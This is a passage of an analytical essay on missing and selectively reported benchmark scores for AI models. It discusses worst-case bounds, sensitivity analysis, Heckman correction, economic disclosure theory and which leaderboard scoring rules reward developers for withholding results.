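| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.95 |
| General ability behind the separate ones | 0.94 |
| Separate abilities that correlate freely | 0.73 |
| General ability plus an unrelated extra for each benchmark | 0.95 |
| The same, but with extras that can correlate | 0.77 |

The structure with general ability plus an extra ability for each benchmark did best overall, because it also had the smallest average error. The two structures that allowed the most correlations did much worse, which suggests that they fitted noise in the data. This result is a problem for recovering withheld scores. In the best structure, a model's extra ability on one benchmark is unrelated to its general ability and to its extra abilities on the others, so its results elsewhere can't be used to predict it. A surprisingly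 bad score reflects this extra ability, so a developer that withholds one removes information that the model's other scores can't replace.

Estimating more abilities also requires more data. A second ability would raise the number of values to estimate in the 2025 study from 253 to 466, leaving fewer than three scores per value. Different mixtures of the two abilities could also produce the same predictions, so the researchers would have to add assumptions about what each ability represents.

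Including a second ability in the statistical model helps most when a developer withholds only one of several tests of that ability. If B's developer had published two other image results, both poor, researchers could use a model with a separate image ability to infer that the third was probably poor too. If the developer withheld every image result, the estimate of B's image ability would depend on its other scores and the researchers' assumptions, and the estimate's interval should be very wide.

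For a public leaderboard, separate ratings by domain are probably more useful than a single rating from a more complicated statistical model. Epoch AI gives an AI model a domain rating only if it has at least two results between 5% and 95% in that domain. Under a rule like this, B would have a coding rating but no image rating, and a reader choosing a model for image work could see that evidence on image tasks was missing.

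## Testing for selective reporting and correcting for it

A missing domain rating shows where evidence about a model is lacking, but not why. To correct a ranking for selective reporting, an analyst needs to know whether developers are withholding bad scores, and can't determine that from the published scores alone.

Suppose 60 of 100 models have a published score on a benchmark, and those scores average 55. The developers of the other 40 models may never have run the test, and their models would also have averaged 55. Or they may have run it, got an average of 42.5 and withheld the results, in which case the true average for all 100 models is 50. The 60 published scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them alone can show whether the other scores are missing not at random (MNAR). An abrupt lower cutoff at 48 in the published scores would be suspicious only if we already knew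 that the full set of scores had no such cutoff.

An analyst can still work out how much the missing scores could matter, or look for evidence outside the table.

### Worst-case bounds

The safest calculation assumes nothing about the missing results. If a model scores s on a share f of the items, its score on the full benchmark must lie between

fs and fs + (1 − f).

Counting every missing item as wrong gives a lower bound on the full score, and counting every one as right gives an upper bound. If a developer reports 70% on 477 of 500 items, its model answered about 334 correctly. The full score is therefore between 66.8% and 71.4%, regardless of why the other 23 items are missing.

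OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but excludes 23 of the 500 tasks because they didn't run reliably on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI listed all 23 and excluded them for its other models too. For the earlier GPT-4.1, it published the lower bound, noting that the score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures.

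| Model | Score on 477 tasks | Lowest possible on 500 | Highest possible on 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.0% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

GPT-5's lowest possible score is above o3's highest, so the missing tasks could not have reversed their order. The missing tasks could have reversed the order of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, because GPT-5 solved only about 19 more of the 477 tasks than GPT-5 mini. The bounds account only for uncertainty from the missing tasks, and a second run of the same 477 could also give a slightly different score.

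Five weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it had fixed the problem and now reported results on all 500 tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5 Codex designed for bug fixes and code generation* gives the new scores as 72.8% for GPT-5 and 74.5% for GPT-5-Codex, a version trained further for programming. GPT-5's new score is inside the bounds, and closer to the lower bound than to the score OpenAI first published. A reader who compared GPT-5's launch score with GPT-5-Codex's score would have put GPT-5 ahead, although it was 1.7 points behind on the full test.

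If GPT-5 did equally well on the original 477 tasks in both runs, it solved only about seven of the 23 missing tasks, or 30%, compared with 75% of the rest. That inference is weak, because solving ten fewer of the original tasks in the second run would also explain the whole drop. Either way, the drop is not evidence that OpenAI chose the tasks to make its models look better. OpenAI gave a technical reason and named the tasks, and other testers had similar trouble. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI itself uses 484.

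Bounds work well here because only 23 of 500 tasks are missing. The width of the bounds equals the missing share, so it is 4.6 points here but 50 points for a model that lacks half of an index's benchmarks. In the four-model example, model B is missing its image score, so the bounds on its overall score are 25 points apart.

A modest assumption can narrow them. Suppose developers withhold a result only when it is worse than the model's other scores would predict. B's predicted image score was 48, so its actual image score would be at most 48 and its overall score at most 64.5. That is below A's 66.5, so A would rank first without anyone having to estimate how far B's image score falls below 48. The assumption can fail, because a developer might skip a test due to its cost when the model would have scored higher than predicted.

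### Lowering missing scores until the ranking changes

Lowering B's predicted image score by 10 points, as in the section on predictions, was one step of a sensitivity analysis. The analyst can keep lowering the predictions for missing scores until the ranking changes, then judge whether developers could plausibly be hiding results that bad.

A renormalised average gives B an image score of 70, and B needs more than 56 to beat A, so B loses first place once the reduction passes 14 points. In general, if one model leads another by g points, and shares m₁ and m₂ of their equally weighted scores are missing, the order changes when the reduction reaches

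g/(m₁ − m₂),

provided m₁ is larger. B leads by 3.5 points and lacks a quarter of its scores, while A lacks none, so the formula gives 3.5/0.25 = 14.

A reduction of 14 points is plausible. In the earlier example of developers who hid any score more than 5 points below expectation, predictions for the hidden scores were about 13 points too high on average. B's first place would therefore be in doubt. By contrast, a model that leads by 5 points with 15% of its scores missing, against a rival with 5% missing, would keep its lead until the reduction reached 50 points, far more than the error in that example.

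Lowering every missing score by the same amount is unfair to models whose scores are missing for reasons other than poor performance. An operator who knows that a model accepts only text shouldn't treat its missing image score as a bad result. Applying the reduction to one developer at a time also helps, since a ranking can be robust to mild selective reporting by every developer but not to heavy selective reporting by one.

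Analysts reviewing research sometimes calculate how many unpublished null results would overturn a finding. Yang and Chen adapt this idea to developers that submit the best of many private versions, asking how many hidden versions would make a published lead statistically unclear. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, only three of 394 leads over the next model down were statistically clear before any correction. The third-placed model's lead was no longer clear if its developer had picked it from three or more versions. Random variation in the choice of test items could explain the other 391 leads even without hidden selection.

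### Looking for patterns in what developers report

A simple test for selective reporting checks whether missing results are related to something the analyst can see. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), a study of AI methods proposed in scientific research, tests whether authors leave out computing costs when those costs are embarrassing. In a sample of 1,122 cases, authors were about equally likely to give a cost whether or not their method had outperformed the alternative (χ² = 0.055, p = 0.81). The test found no link between reporting and performance, but it can't show whether authors hide high costs, because they could do so at the same rate in both groups and the result would be the same.

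Ho and colleagues ran a more relevant test in their work on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight large AI developers had ever published a score on it. If developers favour benchmarks that suit their models, models should look more capable on the optimized-for benchmarks than on the rest.

Benchmarks that no developer had reported tended to be newer and harder, so Ho and colleagues kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. That left nine reported benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had results for the most models. They estimated each model's capability once from each group, using one shared benchmark to put both estimates on the same scale, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks.

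On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year of progress, but at their own rate of 0.55 units a year it is nearer to a fifth, or about two and a half months. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they split the benchmarks into two random groups 100 times for each shared benchmark and measured the gap each time. The p-values, the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. They concluded that there was no statistically significant evidence of developers optimising for benchmarks or reporting them strategically.

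That describes the result fairly, but the test could easily have missed a real effect. If we treat the average p-value as coming from a single test with normally distributed errors, the difference would have had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant at the 5% level. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the true difference would have to be about 0.3 to 0.4 units, or six to eight months of progress. The ten best models in the study were all within about 0.2 units of one another, and GPT-5 led o3 by only 0.14. Selective reporting could therefore change the order of the top models without this test detecting it.

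A significant result would also have been hard to interpret. Developers may train for the benchmarks they plan to report, which raises their scores on those benchmarks even if they publish every result. The test is poorly suited to finding withheld scores, because many of its data didn't come from developers. Epoch AI ran three of the nine reported benchmarks itself, and in its September 2026 list of sources, developers' own reports are the source for only one of the nine, Cybench. If a developer hid its SWE-bench Verified score, Epoch AI's own result would still be in the data. The test can mainly detect training for benchmarks and a preference for advertising flattering ones.

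A small average gain across developers can still distort the ranking if the gains are uneven. If every company's models gained 0.12 units, the ranking would stay the same. If one company's models gained 0.5 and the others' gained nothing, the average could still be small, but that company's models would be ranked too high.

### Heckman's selection model

Economists have a method that tries to estimate the selection and remove it. James Heckman published it in 1979 for problems such as estimating wages when only people with jobs have a recorded wage. It uses two equations, one for whether a score appears and one for the score itself:

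published if w·γ + u > 0

score = f(x) + ε

Here x holds whatever predicts the score, such as the model's results elsewhere and the benchmark's difficulty. The list w holds whatever predicts publication, and γ gives the weight of each entry. The terms u and ε cover everything the analyst can't see. Heckman assumed that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, developers are more likely to publish results that are better than expected. If ρ is zero, the missing scores cause no bias once the analyst has accounted for x and w.

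With u scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and σ as the standard deviation of ε, the average published score is

f(x) + ρσλ, where λ = φ(w·γ)/Φ(w·γ).

Φ(w·γ) is the chance of publication, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the same point. The inverse Mills ratio, λ, is large when publication is unlikely, because a score published despite a low chance of publication was probably unusual in some way. The table uses ρ = 0.5 and σ = 8 points.

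| Chance of publication | λ | Published scores, compared with expectation | Unpublished scores, compared with expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | +0.8 | −7.0 |
| 50% | 0.80 | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| 10% | 1.75 | +7.0 | −0.8 |

When nearly everyone publishes a benchmark, a missing score is a bad sign. When hardly anyone does, it means very little.

The analyst first fits the publication equation to the whole table, using only whether each cell is full or empty. This gives a λ for every published score. The analyst then fits the score equation to the published scores, with λ as an extra predictor. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the equation predicts scores with the selection removed.

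λ has to be distinguishable from the other predictors. If the same facts predict both publication and scores, λ is just another function of x. An analyst who sees high published scores for certain models then can't tell whether those models are good or their developers publish selectively, except by assuming that the errors are exactly normally distributed.

An instrument solves this problem. It is a variable that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself. Suppose some developers write under a strict page limit and publish 50% of their results, while others have more room and publish 90%, and the limit is unrelated to how good their models are. With the numbers in the table, published scores under the strict limit would be 2.4 points higher on average, because those developers drop more of their weak results. Dividing 2.4 by the difference in λ, which is 0.6, gives ρσ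 = 4. If the two groups' average published scores were the same, there would be no sign of selection.

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Gunner Howe, measures how much the correction depends on the instrument. Howe generated artificial data with ρ = 0.9 and known true values, and looked at the region where most values were missing. Prediction intervals that should have covered 90% of the true values covered 64% with no correction. With an instrument, Heckman's two-step method covered 89% and had almost no bias. Without one, it covered 40%, and its predictions were off by more than 1.5σ. Another common fix gives more weight to the kinds of case that seldom appear, which doesn't help if the few published scores are the lucky ones. It covered only 43%, even though Howe supplied the exact probabilities.

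Howe then fitted the model to real reporting, using archived tables from Papers with Code, a website that collected published machine-learning results. For each task, Howe took the eight datasets that papers reported most often and, without an instrument, used a method's other results to predict both its score on a dataset and whether a paper would report that score. These are the 13 fits mentioned in the first section. Eight of them failed, with ρ ending at exactly 1 or −1, its limits. Those values would mean that the unseen reasons for publishing are perfectly correlated with the surprise in the score, which isn't credible. They are a familiar sign that the data can't determine ρ.

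The sign of ρ varied across the other five fits, and the machine translation fit implied that researchers prefer to publish unexpectedly bad results. Howe treats all this as a warning about the method rather than an estimate of the bias, which seems right. It also isn't evidence that selective reporting is absent.

Howe suggests page limits at publication venues and dataset release dates as possible instruments. Neither looks ideal for commercial models. Company blog posts have no page limit, and a benchmark's release date may affect scores directly, since developers have had longer to train for older tests. A leaderboard operator could create a better instrument by offering free test runs for randomly chosen pairs of models and benchmarks. The offer would make publication more likely, and random selection can't depend on how good the model is.

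### Gaps that an outsider later filled

The most direct evidence on selective reporting comes from running a test that the developer left out. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, blamed faulty tests that could reject correct solutions. When Vals AI ran the benchmark on the later GPT-5.6 Sol, the model scored 96.2%, third out of 88 models and 0.8 points behind the leader. OpenAI had therefore left out a strong result rather than one that showed its models falling behind. A prediction of this model's score could have been at most 3.8 points too high, because the scale ends at 100%.

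One case can't show what developers usually do, and this one is unusual because OpenAI explained its decision publicly. The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's launch score are weak evidence in the other direction, since including them seems to have lowered the model's score by about two points. Neither case includes a prediction made beforehand. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions typically miss by nearly 5 points, so a shortfall of two or three points on a single test would be unremarkable.

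Reruns of published results give broader but less direct evidence of selective reporting. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. They ran each model on 11 datasets with about 40 differently worded instructions per dataset. For most of the models, published scores tended to be above the median of the reruns, as they would be if developers had tried several wordings and reported the best. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best wordings and the other models used their defaults.

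Scores above the median can have other explanations. A developer may recommend a certain instruction because the model was trained on it, in which case a sensible user would also score above the median. Some published scores were also far too low, including those of one family of models on three of the datasets. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen say that developers may pick a favourable wording without meaning to game the results.

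A proper test of withholding would need many independent results. For each model and benchmark that an independent group has tested, an analyst could subtract the predicted score from the independent one, then compare benchmarks where the developer published its own result with those where it didn't. If developers hide disappointing scores, the independent scores should fall further below prediction where the developer published nothing. Both sets of benchmarks need independent scores because, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos note, a change of testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

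If the differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, about 63 results in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point gap. Reuel and colleagues found 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, which could supply the first group. The second could come from Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, which records the source of every score. About half of its scores come from outside the model's developer. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

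Training for the test would also distort this comparison, because developers probably train hardest for the benchmarks they publish. The analyst could reduce the problem by using only benchmarks that a developer reported for its previous model. The developer had a reason to train for all of those, so selective reporting would be a more likely explanation for a shortfall on the ones it then dropped.

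## Checking whether a rule rewards silence

Before publishing a ranking, an operator can use arithmetic alone to check whether the scoring rule gives developers a reason to withhold scores, though showing that they have done so takes evidence from outside the table. For this check, the operator assumes that each developer knows its model's score on every benchmark, knows the rule and can't lie, but publishes a score only if that raises the model's overall result.

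A rule is truthful if publishing another true result never lowers a model's score. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an equivalent definition for programs that accept or reject applicants. If a truthful program would accept an applicant with some facts missing, it must also accept that applicant when they supply those facts.

Suppose a benchmark has weight w and the operator replaces any missing score with a fixed value v. A score of x adds wx to the overall score if the developer publishes it and wv if not. Withholding therefore gains w(v − x) points, so the developer withholds exactly the scores below v. If the operator replaces missing scores on the image benchmark with its median of 50, B's developer gains (50 − 30)/4, or 5 points, by withholding B's score of 30. Students applying to American colleges that don't require test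 scores have the same choice. In the model in *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2024), a student submits a score only if it is higher than the one the college would otherwise assume.

### BenchLM's claim about its blend

A rule is truthful only if withholding a score never raises a model's overall score. For each of the 16 scores in the four-model example, we can check whether withholding it would raise the model's overall score if developers published the other 15. It would for six scores under a renormalised average, nine under the half-and-half blend, eight under the median and none if missing scores are filled with zero. If the fill is the lowest published score, withholding would help for four scores, one on each benchmark. The score that benefits is always the lowest on its benchmark, because withholding it raises the fill to the next-lowest.

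BenchLM claimed that its blend made full disclosure strictly dominant, meaning that a developer would always score higher by publishing everything, whatever its rivals did. Model B is a counterexample. Its true image score is 30, but the blend would replace a missing image score with 60, so withholding the score raises B's overall result from 60 to 67.5 and moves it ahead of A. The developers of the other three models would also gain by withholding their lowest scores. C would gain by withholding any one of its four scores, because half of each fill comes from the benchmark's median and C is below the median on every benchmark.

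Withholding one score can also make it worthwhile to withhold more. Leaving out its image score raises B's average over its published results, which raises the fill for any other score it withholds. If B published only its coding score of 80, the blend would give it 67.5 for maths and 65 each for knowledge and images. Its overall score would be 69.4, the highest it could get. A renormalised average would give B an overall score of 80 for the same result.

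### Ranking by a lower confidence limit

The wider uncertainty ranges that BenchLM adopted later reduce the reward for withholding if the operator ranks models by the lower end of their intervals. B's predicted image score was 48, with a 90% interval that went down to 34.5. Using the lower end, B's overall score is 61.1 if it withholds and 60 if it publishes. B's developer still gains by withholding, but by 1.1 points instead of 4.5, and A stays first. If the interval is accurate, only about 5% of scores fall below its lower end, so few developers would have a reason to withhold.

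The protection weakens as a developer withholds more scores. If the operator treats prediction errors as independent, the errors partly cancel, and the overall interval grows more slowly than the number of missing scores. One missing score counts as 13.5 points below its prediction, but ten missing scores each count as only 4.3 points below theirs. The operator could instead assume that the errors all go the same way, which keeps the deduction at 13.5 points per missing score. An honest developer whose new model lacks scores on half of 20 benchmarks would then lose almost 7 points overall.

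### What each rule rewards

The table applies the same check to the rules covered so far. The rows up to linking are about benchmark scores, and the rest are about single items.

| Rule | What it rewards | Whom it punishes unfairly | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renormalised average | Withholding scores below the model's own average | Models with all their results published | Publish only the best score |
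| Half-and-half blend | Withholding scores below the midpoint of the benchmark's median and the model's average | Models with all their results published | Publish only the best scores, which raises the other fills |
| Median | Withholding below-median scores | Strong models with innocent gaps | Skip tests the model would do badly on |
| Average over compatible rankings | Withholding bottom-half places | Strong models with innocent gaps | Skip tests with many strong rivals |
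| Lowest published score | Withholding last place | Good models with innocent gaps | Withhold several weak models' scores, which raises the fill |
| Zero, or the worst-case lower bound | Publishing everything | Any model with an innocent gap | Lobby for tests that rivals can't take |
| Complete cases only | Publishing everything, if being ranked is worth it | Models with one innocent gap | Withhold one score to keep a weak model off the table |
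| Pairwise comparison | Withholding the worst results against rivals | Models with all their results published | Publish only where the model has an edge |
| Predicted scores | Withholding scores below the prediction | Models with untested strengths | Test privately and compare with the prediction |
| Predictions lowered for suspected withholding | Withholding scores below the lowered prediction | Models with innocent gaps | Withhold only the worst surprises |
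| Lower confidence limit | Withholding scores below the limit | New models with few results | Withhold many scores at once |
| Linking | Withholding scores below what the other results imply | Models with all their results published | Leave out a known weak subject |
| Plain accuracy | Guessing | Models that abstain when unsure | Answer everything |
| Accuracy on attempted items | Skipping items with below-average chances | Models that try hard items | Answer only the surest items |
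| Harmonic mean of the two | Guessing above a cutoff that rises with the score | Cautious models with low scores | Tune the answer rate to the cutoff |
| Hallucination rate | Abstaining | Accurate models that rarely abstain | Abstain on everything |
| Error penalty or abstention credit | Abstaining below the threshold | Models tuned to another threshold | Train a copy for the one penalty |
| Ability estimate that ignores skips | Skipping likely errors | Models that answer everything | Train the model to skip likely errors |
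| Ability estimate from forced answers | Knowing more, or guessing better | Models with filters that block items | Improve the guesses |

### The only fixed fill that deters everyone

If a fixed fill is higher than the lowest possible score, a developer gains by withholding any score below the fill. Only a fill at the lowest possible score therefore deters every developer, but it also penalizes models with innocent gaps. If A's image run had crashed and nobody had repeated it, a fill of zero would cut A's overall score from 66.5 to 54 and put A behind B, even though A beats B on every benchmark.

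Filling a missing result with zero can also reward withholding, because scores can be negative when errors are penalised. With an error penalty of 1, o4-mini scored −51 on SimpleQA, so its developer would gain 51 points on that benchmark by withholding the result. The fill would have to be −100 to deter every developer. This is another reason to convert penalised scores to the credit form before averaging, because the lowest possible score on that scale is zero.

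### Why silence can unravel

Economists have a more optimistic argument, in which readers draw conclusions from a gap and nobody has to choose a score to fill it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie, but may say nothing. If there were three apples, the seller could have said "at least three" and charged more, so a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. In general, buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has told them, so a seller does best by telling them everything.

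The same thing would happen with benchmark scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose only developers with scores above 50 publish. The missing scores then average 25, and readers who know this will assume a score of 25 for any model without a published score. Every developer with a score between 25 and 50 now gains by publishing, which lowers the average of the missing scores to 12.5. Developers above 12.5 then publish, and so on towards zero. This process, which economists call unravelling, can't stop earlier because the best hidden score is always above the average hidden score.

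Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. The buyer's best strategy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman responds by disclosing everything. Milgrom assumes that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding. A leaderboard only partly meets the second condition, because anyone can see that a cell is empty but not whether the developer has a score to put in it.

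### When some gaps are innocent

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about news that would move their share price without affecting future earnings. In Dye's model, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, some managers have no news and can't prove it. Investors can't tell them from managers with bad news, so they treat all silent firms alike, which benefits the managers with bad news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, likewise find that investors' doubt about what managers know leads to partial disclosure.

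To apply this to a benchmark, suppose scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a share q of models are untested for innocent reasons. Their scores would average 50. The other developers know their scores and withhold those below some threshold T. If the operator sets the fill equal to the average missing score, then T is also the fill, because developers withhold exactly what is below it. The missing scores belong to two groups:

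- the untested models, which make up a share q of all models and average 50
- the withheld scores, which make up a share (1 − q)T/100 and average T/2.

Setting T equal to the average over both groups gives

T = [50q + (1 − q)T²/200] / [q + (1 − q)T/100],

and the solution is

T = 100√q/(1 + √q).

For q = 0.25, the fill settles at 33.3. An operator who started with a fill of 50 and kept updating it to the average missing score would reach 35 after one update and 33.4 after two. The share of models without a score is √q.

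| Innocently untested models (q) | Fill | Models without a score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% |
| 25% | 33.3 | 50% |
| 4% | 16.7 | 20% |
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% |

As q falls to zero, the fill also falls to zero and unravelling is complete again, but the fill falls slowly. Even if only 1% of models are innocently untested, developers withhold 9% of the scores they know, and nine out of ten gaps are strategic.

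The fill matches the average missing score, but it is too low on average for untested models and too high on average for models that withheld scores. At q = 0.25, the fill is 33.3. Untested models would have averaged 50, so they lose 16.7 points on average. Withheld scores average 16.7, so those models gain 16.7 points on average. Smith adds, citing Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), that no other pattern of disclosure would make the average missing score lower. If the operator knows q and the spread of scores, that average therefore cannot fall below 33.3, though individual scores can be much lower.

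An operator who predicts each missing score can make the same adjustment to the predictions. If scores vary around their predictions in a bell curve and q is 0.25, Smith's version of the equation puts the fill about 0.55 standard deviations below the prediction. For B, whose prediction of 48 had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, this gives an image fill of 43.5 and an overall score of 63.4. B is correctly ranked second but still gains 3.4 points from the missing image score. Smith also shows that the share of news that managers disclose doesn't depend on the average or spread of the bell curve. A company known for strong models would therefore be no more likely to publish a result than one known for weaker models, once readers had allowed for its reputation.

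In practice, q can change with the rule. At a fill of 33.3, a developer that hasn't run the test could run it, publish the score if it is above 33.3 and hide it otherwise. Its model would get 55.6 on average, a gain of 22 points. If tests were cheap, most developers would run them, q would shrink and the fill would fall. Expensive tests keep q high, so developers hiding bad scores can plausibly claim they never ran the test.

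Publication costs can also stop the unravelling, as Smith explains using work by Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). Suppose publishing a score costs the equivalent of c points, for example because an outsider has to verify it. When scores are evenly spread, developers then withhold those below 2c. If the cost were worth 5 points, they would withhold the bottom tenth of scores, even if every developer had run the test.

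These models may underestimate how often companies disclose bad news. Smith notes that managers often do so, and more often than the theory can explain, perhaps to gain a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. AI developers might publish weak results for similar reasons, but a leaderboard operator can't rely on this when the top scores are close.

### What truthfulness costs in accuracy

Krishnaswamy and colleagues measured how much accuracy a decision-maker loses by using a truthful rule. They also start from the idea that the problem arises because some applicants lack documents for innocent reasons. If a lender knew that every applicant had every document, it could reject anyone who left one out. The researchers assume that the lender has honest past data to learn from and that future applicants will withhold whatever hurts them.

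This limits whom the lender or college can accept. Suppose a college wants to accept applicants who submit only a high score on the ACT, one of the two main American admissions tests. It must then also accept those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, since they could leave out the SAT. Krishnaswamy and colleagues built three methods that respect this constraint:

- MINCUT labels each combination of facts in the past data "accept" or "reject", choosing the labels that make the fewest errors without giving anyone a reason to withhold. It is optimal when the lender knows the true distribution of applicants, but it can fit a small sample too closely.
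- Hill-Climbing trains several classifiers, each of which needs a fixed set of facts and rejects anyone who lacks one of them. An applicant needs to satisfy only one classifier, so supplying more facts can only help. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier has this structure.
- Incentive-Compatible Logistic Regression (IC-LR) adds up points for each fact. A missing fact earns zero and no fact can earn less than zero.

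They tested the methods on credit applications from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan, balanced so that random guessing would be right half the time. They deleted 20% of the facts at random to create gaps that weren't caused by applicants withholding information. For comparison, they used an ordinary logistic regression that fills each gap with the average or most common value. The table gives the accuracy with all the available facts, after sorting numerical values into categories.

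| Data | Ordinary method, honest applicants | Ordinary method, applicants who withhold | IC-LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

When applicants were honest, the truthful method was 0.4 to 3 points less accurate than the ordinary one. When they withheld facts, the ordinary method lost 9 to 28 points of accuracy and did no better than chance on two of the datasets.

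The other truthful methods lost more accuracy in some tests. With only four facts per applicant and no sorting into categories, Hill-Climbing was 0.4 to 5.5 points less accurate than the ordinary method when applicants were honest. Even when applicants withheld facts, it had no real advantage on the Australian and Polish data, because the fill values there happened to count against applicants, who therefore gained little by withholding. MINCUT, given all the facts without the sorting, had accuracy close to chance on all four datasets.

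The results suggest that a rule can be truthful with little loss in performance, but this may not hold for leaderboards. Lenders sort applicants into two groups, whereas a leaderboard has to rank models that may be a point apart. Leaderboard operators also lack past data free of selective reporting, since developers chose which of their old scores to publish.

IC-LR treats a gap much as a weighted average with zero fills does. Hill-Climbing suggests a less familiar rule for leaderboards. The operator could fix two panels of tests in advance, one with all four benchmarks and one without images, and give each model the higher of its averages on the panels it has completed. A would score 72, B 70, C 55 and D 48.75, which is the correct order. B would gain nothing by hiding its image score, since it would get 70 either way, and a text-only model wouldn't be penalized for a test it can't take.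 However, B's weakness on images would no longer count against it. The rule is truthful because it leaves out the bad result that the developer would otherwise hide, so the operator would still need to display that result for anyone who wants a model for image work.

### How people respond to silence

The unravelling argument also depends on readers being suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or stay silent. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld.

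Trusting readers make withholding more common. In the example with q = 0.25, the average missing score would settle at 33.3 if readers were fully sceptical. Suppose they instead assume it is about 45. Developers then withhold everything below 45, and the missing scores average about 34, so readers overrate the models with missing scores by 11 points. The laboratory result suggests that feedback could reduce this error, but leaderboard readers rarely get any because few withheld scores ever become public. Players in a short game may also be less wary than a company choosing a supplier.

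College admissions show how people withhold scores outside the laboratory. About a third of the more than 900 colleges that use the Common Application didn't require test scores in 2019, and 95% didn't in the 2021–22 season, during the pandemic. Dessein and colleagues cite a study of that season by McManus, Howell and Hurwitz, who found that students withheld low scores and considered their other qualifications, each college's selectivity and what it said about missing scores. Fewer than half of the early-decision applicants in autumn 2022 reportedly submitted a score.

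Many colleges promise not to penalise applicants for a missing score. Dessein and colleagues interpret this as assuming the score that a student's other qualifications predict, without considering why it is missing. A leaderboard does the same when it ranks models using predictions for their missing scores, without adjusting for why they are missing. Students with good grades and poor test scores benefit, while some with middling grades and scores lose the place they would have had if everyone had submitted. A college could make everyone submit by assuming a low enough score for those who don't.

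It is puzzling that some colleges make test scores optional. In *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2025) identify broad conditions under which requiring scores is never worse for a college, since it can always decide how much weight to give them. They attribute optional policies to social pressure. Outsiders may object if a college admits a student with a low score, but they have less to object to if nobody has seen the score. This explanation gives little support to optional reporting on leaderboards, which are meant to inform outsiders.

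Dessein and colleagues also note that colleges are ranked partly on their students' average test scores, and that only submitted scores count. They cite Conlin, Dickert-Conlin and Chapman (2013) for evidence that some colleges consider this when making admission decisions. A renormalised average gives developers the same incentive to keep low scores out of the average.

### Why items need a different test

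Giving a model a fixed credit t for skipping an item is like filling in a missing benchmark with a fixed score. The model gains by abstaining whenever p, its chance of being right, is below t. By the definition used for benchmarks, the only truthful credit would be zero, but that is plain accuracy, which rewards blind guessing.

A developer that withholds a benchmark score knows the result and keeps readers from learning it. When a model abstains on an item, its answer may be wrong, and the user is better off without that answer if p, its probability of being right, is below the user's own threshold. A leaderboard operator can therefore reasonably reward models for abstaining on items while refusing to reward developers for withholding scores for whole benchmarks.

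This works only if the model itself decides when to abstain, before anyone marks the answers. A developer that could relabel answers after marking could turn every wrong one into an abstention. With a credit of 0.25 per abstention, this would raise o4-mini's SimpleQA score from 24 to 43, above the 35 that GPT-5-thinking-mini scores without relabelling. Any item that a developer removes after marking should therefore count as wrong.

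## Setting the rules for what must be reported

Nearly every scoring rule for missing benchmark results either gives developers a reason to withhold results or penalises models whose results are missing for innocent reasons. A leaderboard operator can avoid part of this problem by changing how it collects results so that fewer go missing.

### Running the tests on a fixed list

If a leaderboard's operator runs every test, developers no longer decide which results to publish. The main drawback is the expense, but the operator's set-up may also suit some models poorly. Epoch AI gives no points for a GPQA Diamond answer in the wrong format, and three older models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI also measured a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% (±3 points), compared with a reported score of 65%. It thinks different settings explain the gap.

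An operator can test only the models it has access to, so Epoch AI has no test results of its own for models that companies use only internally.

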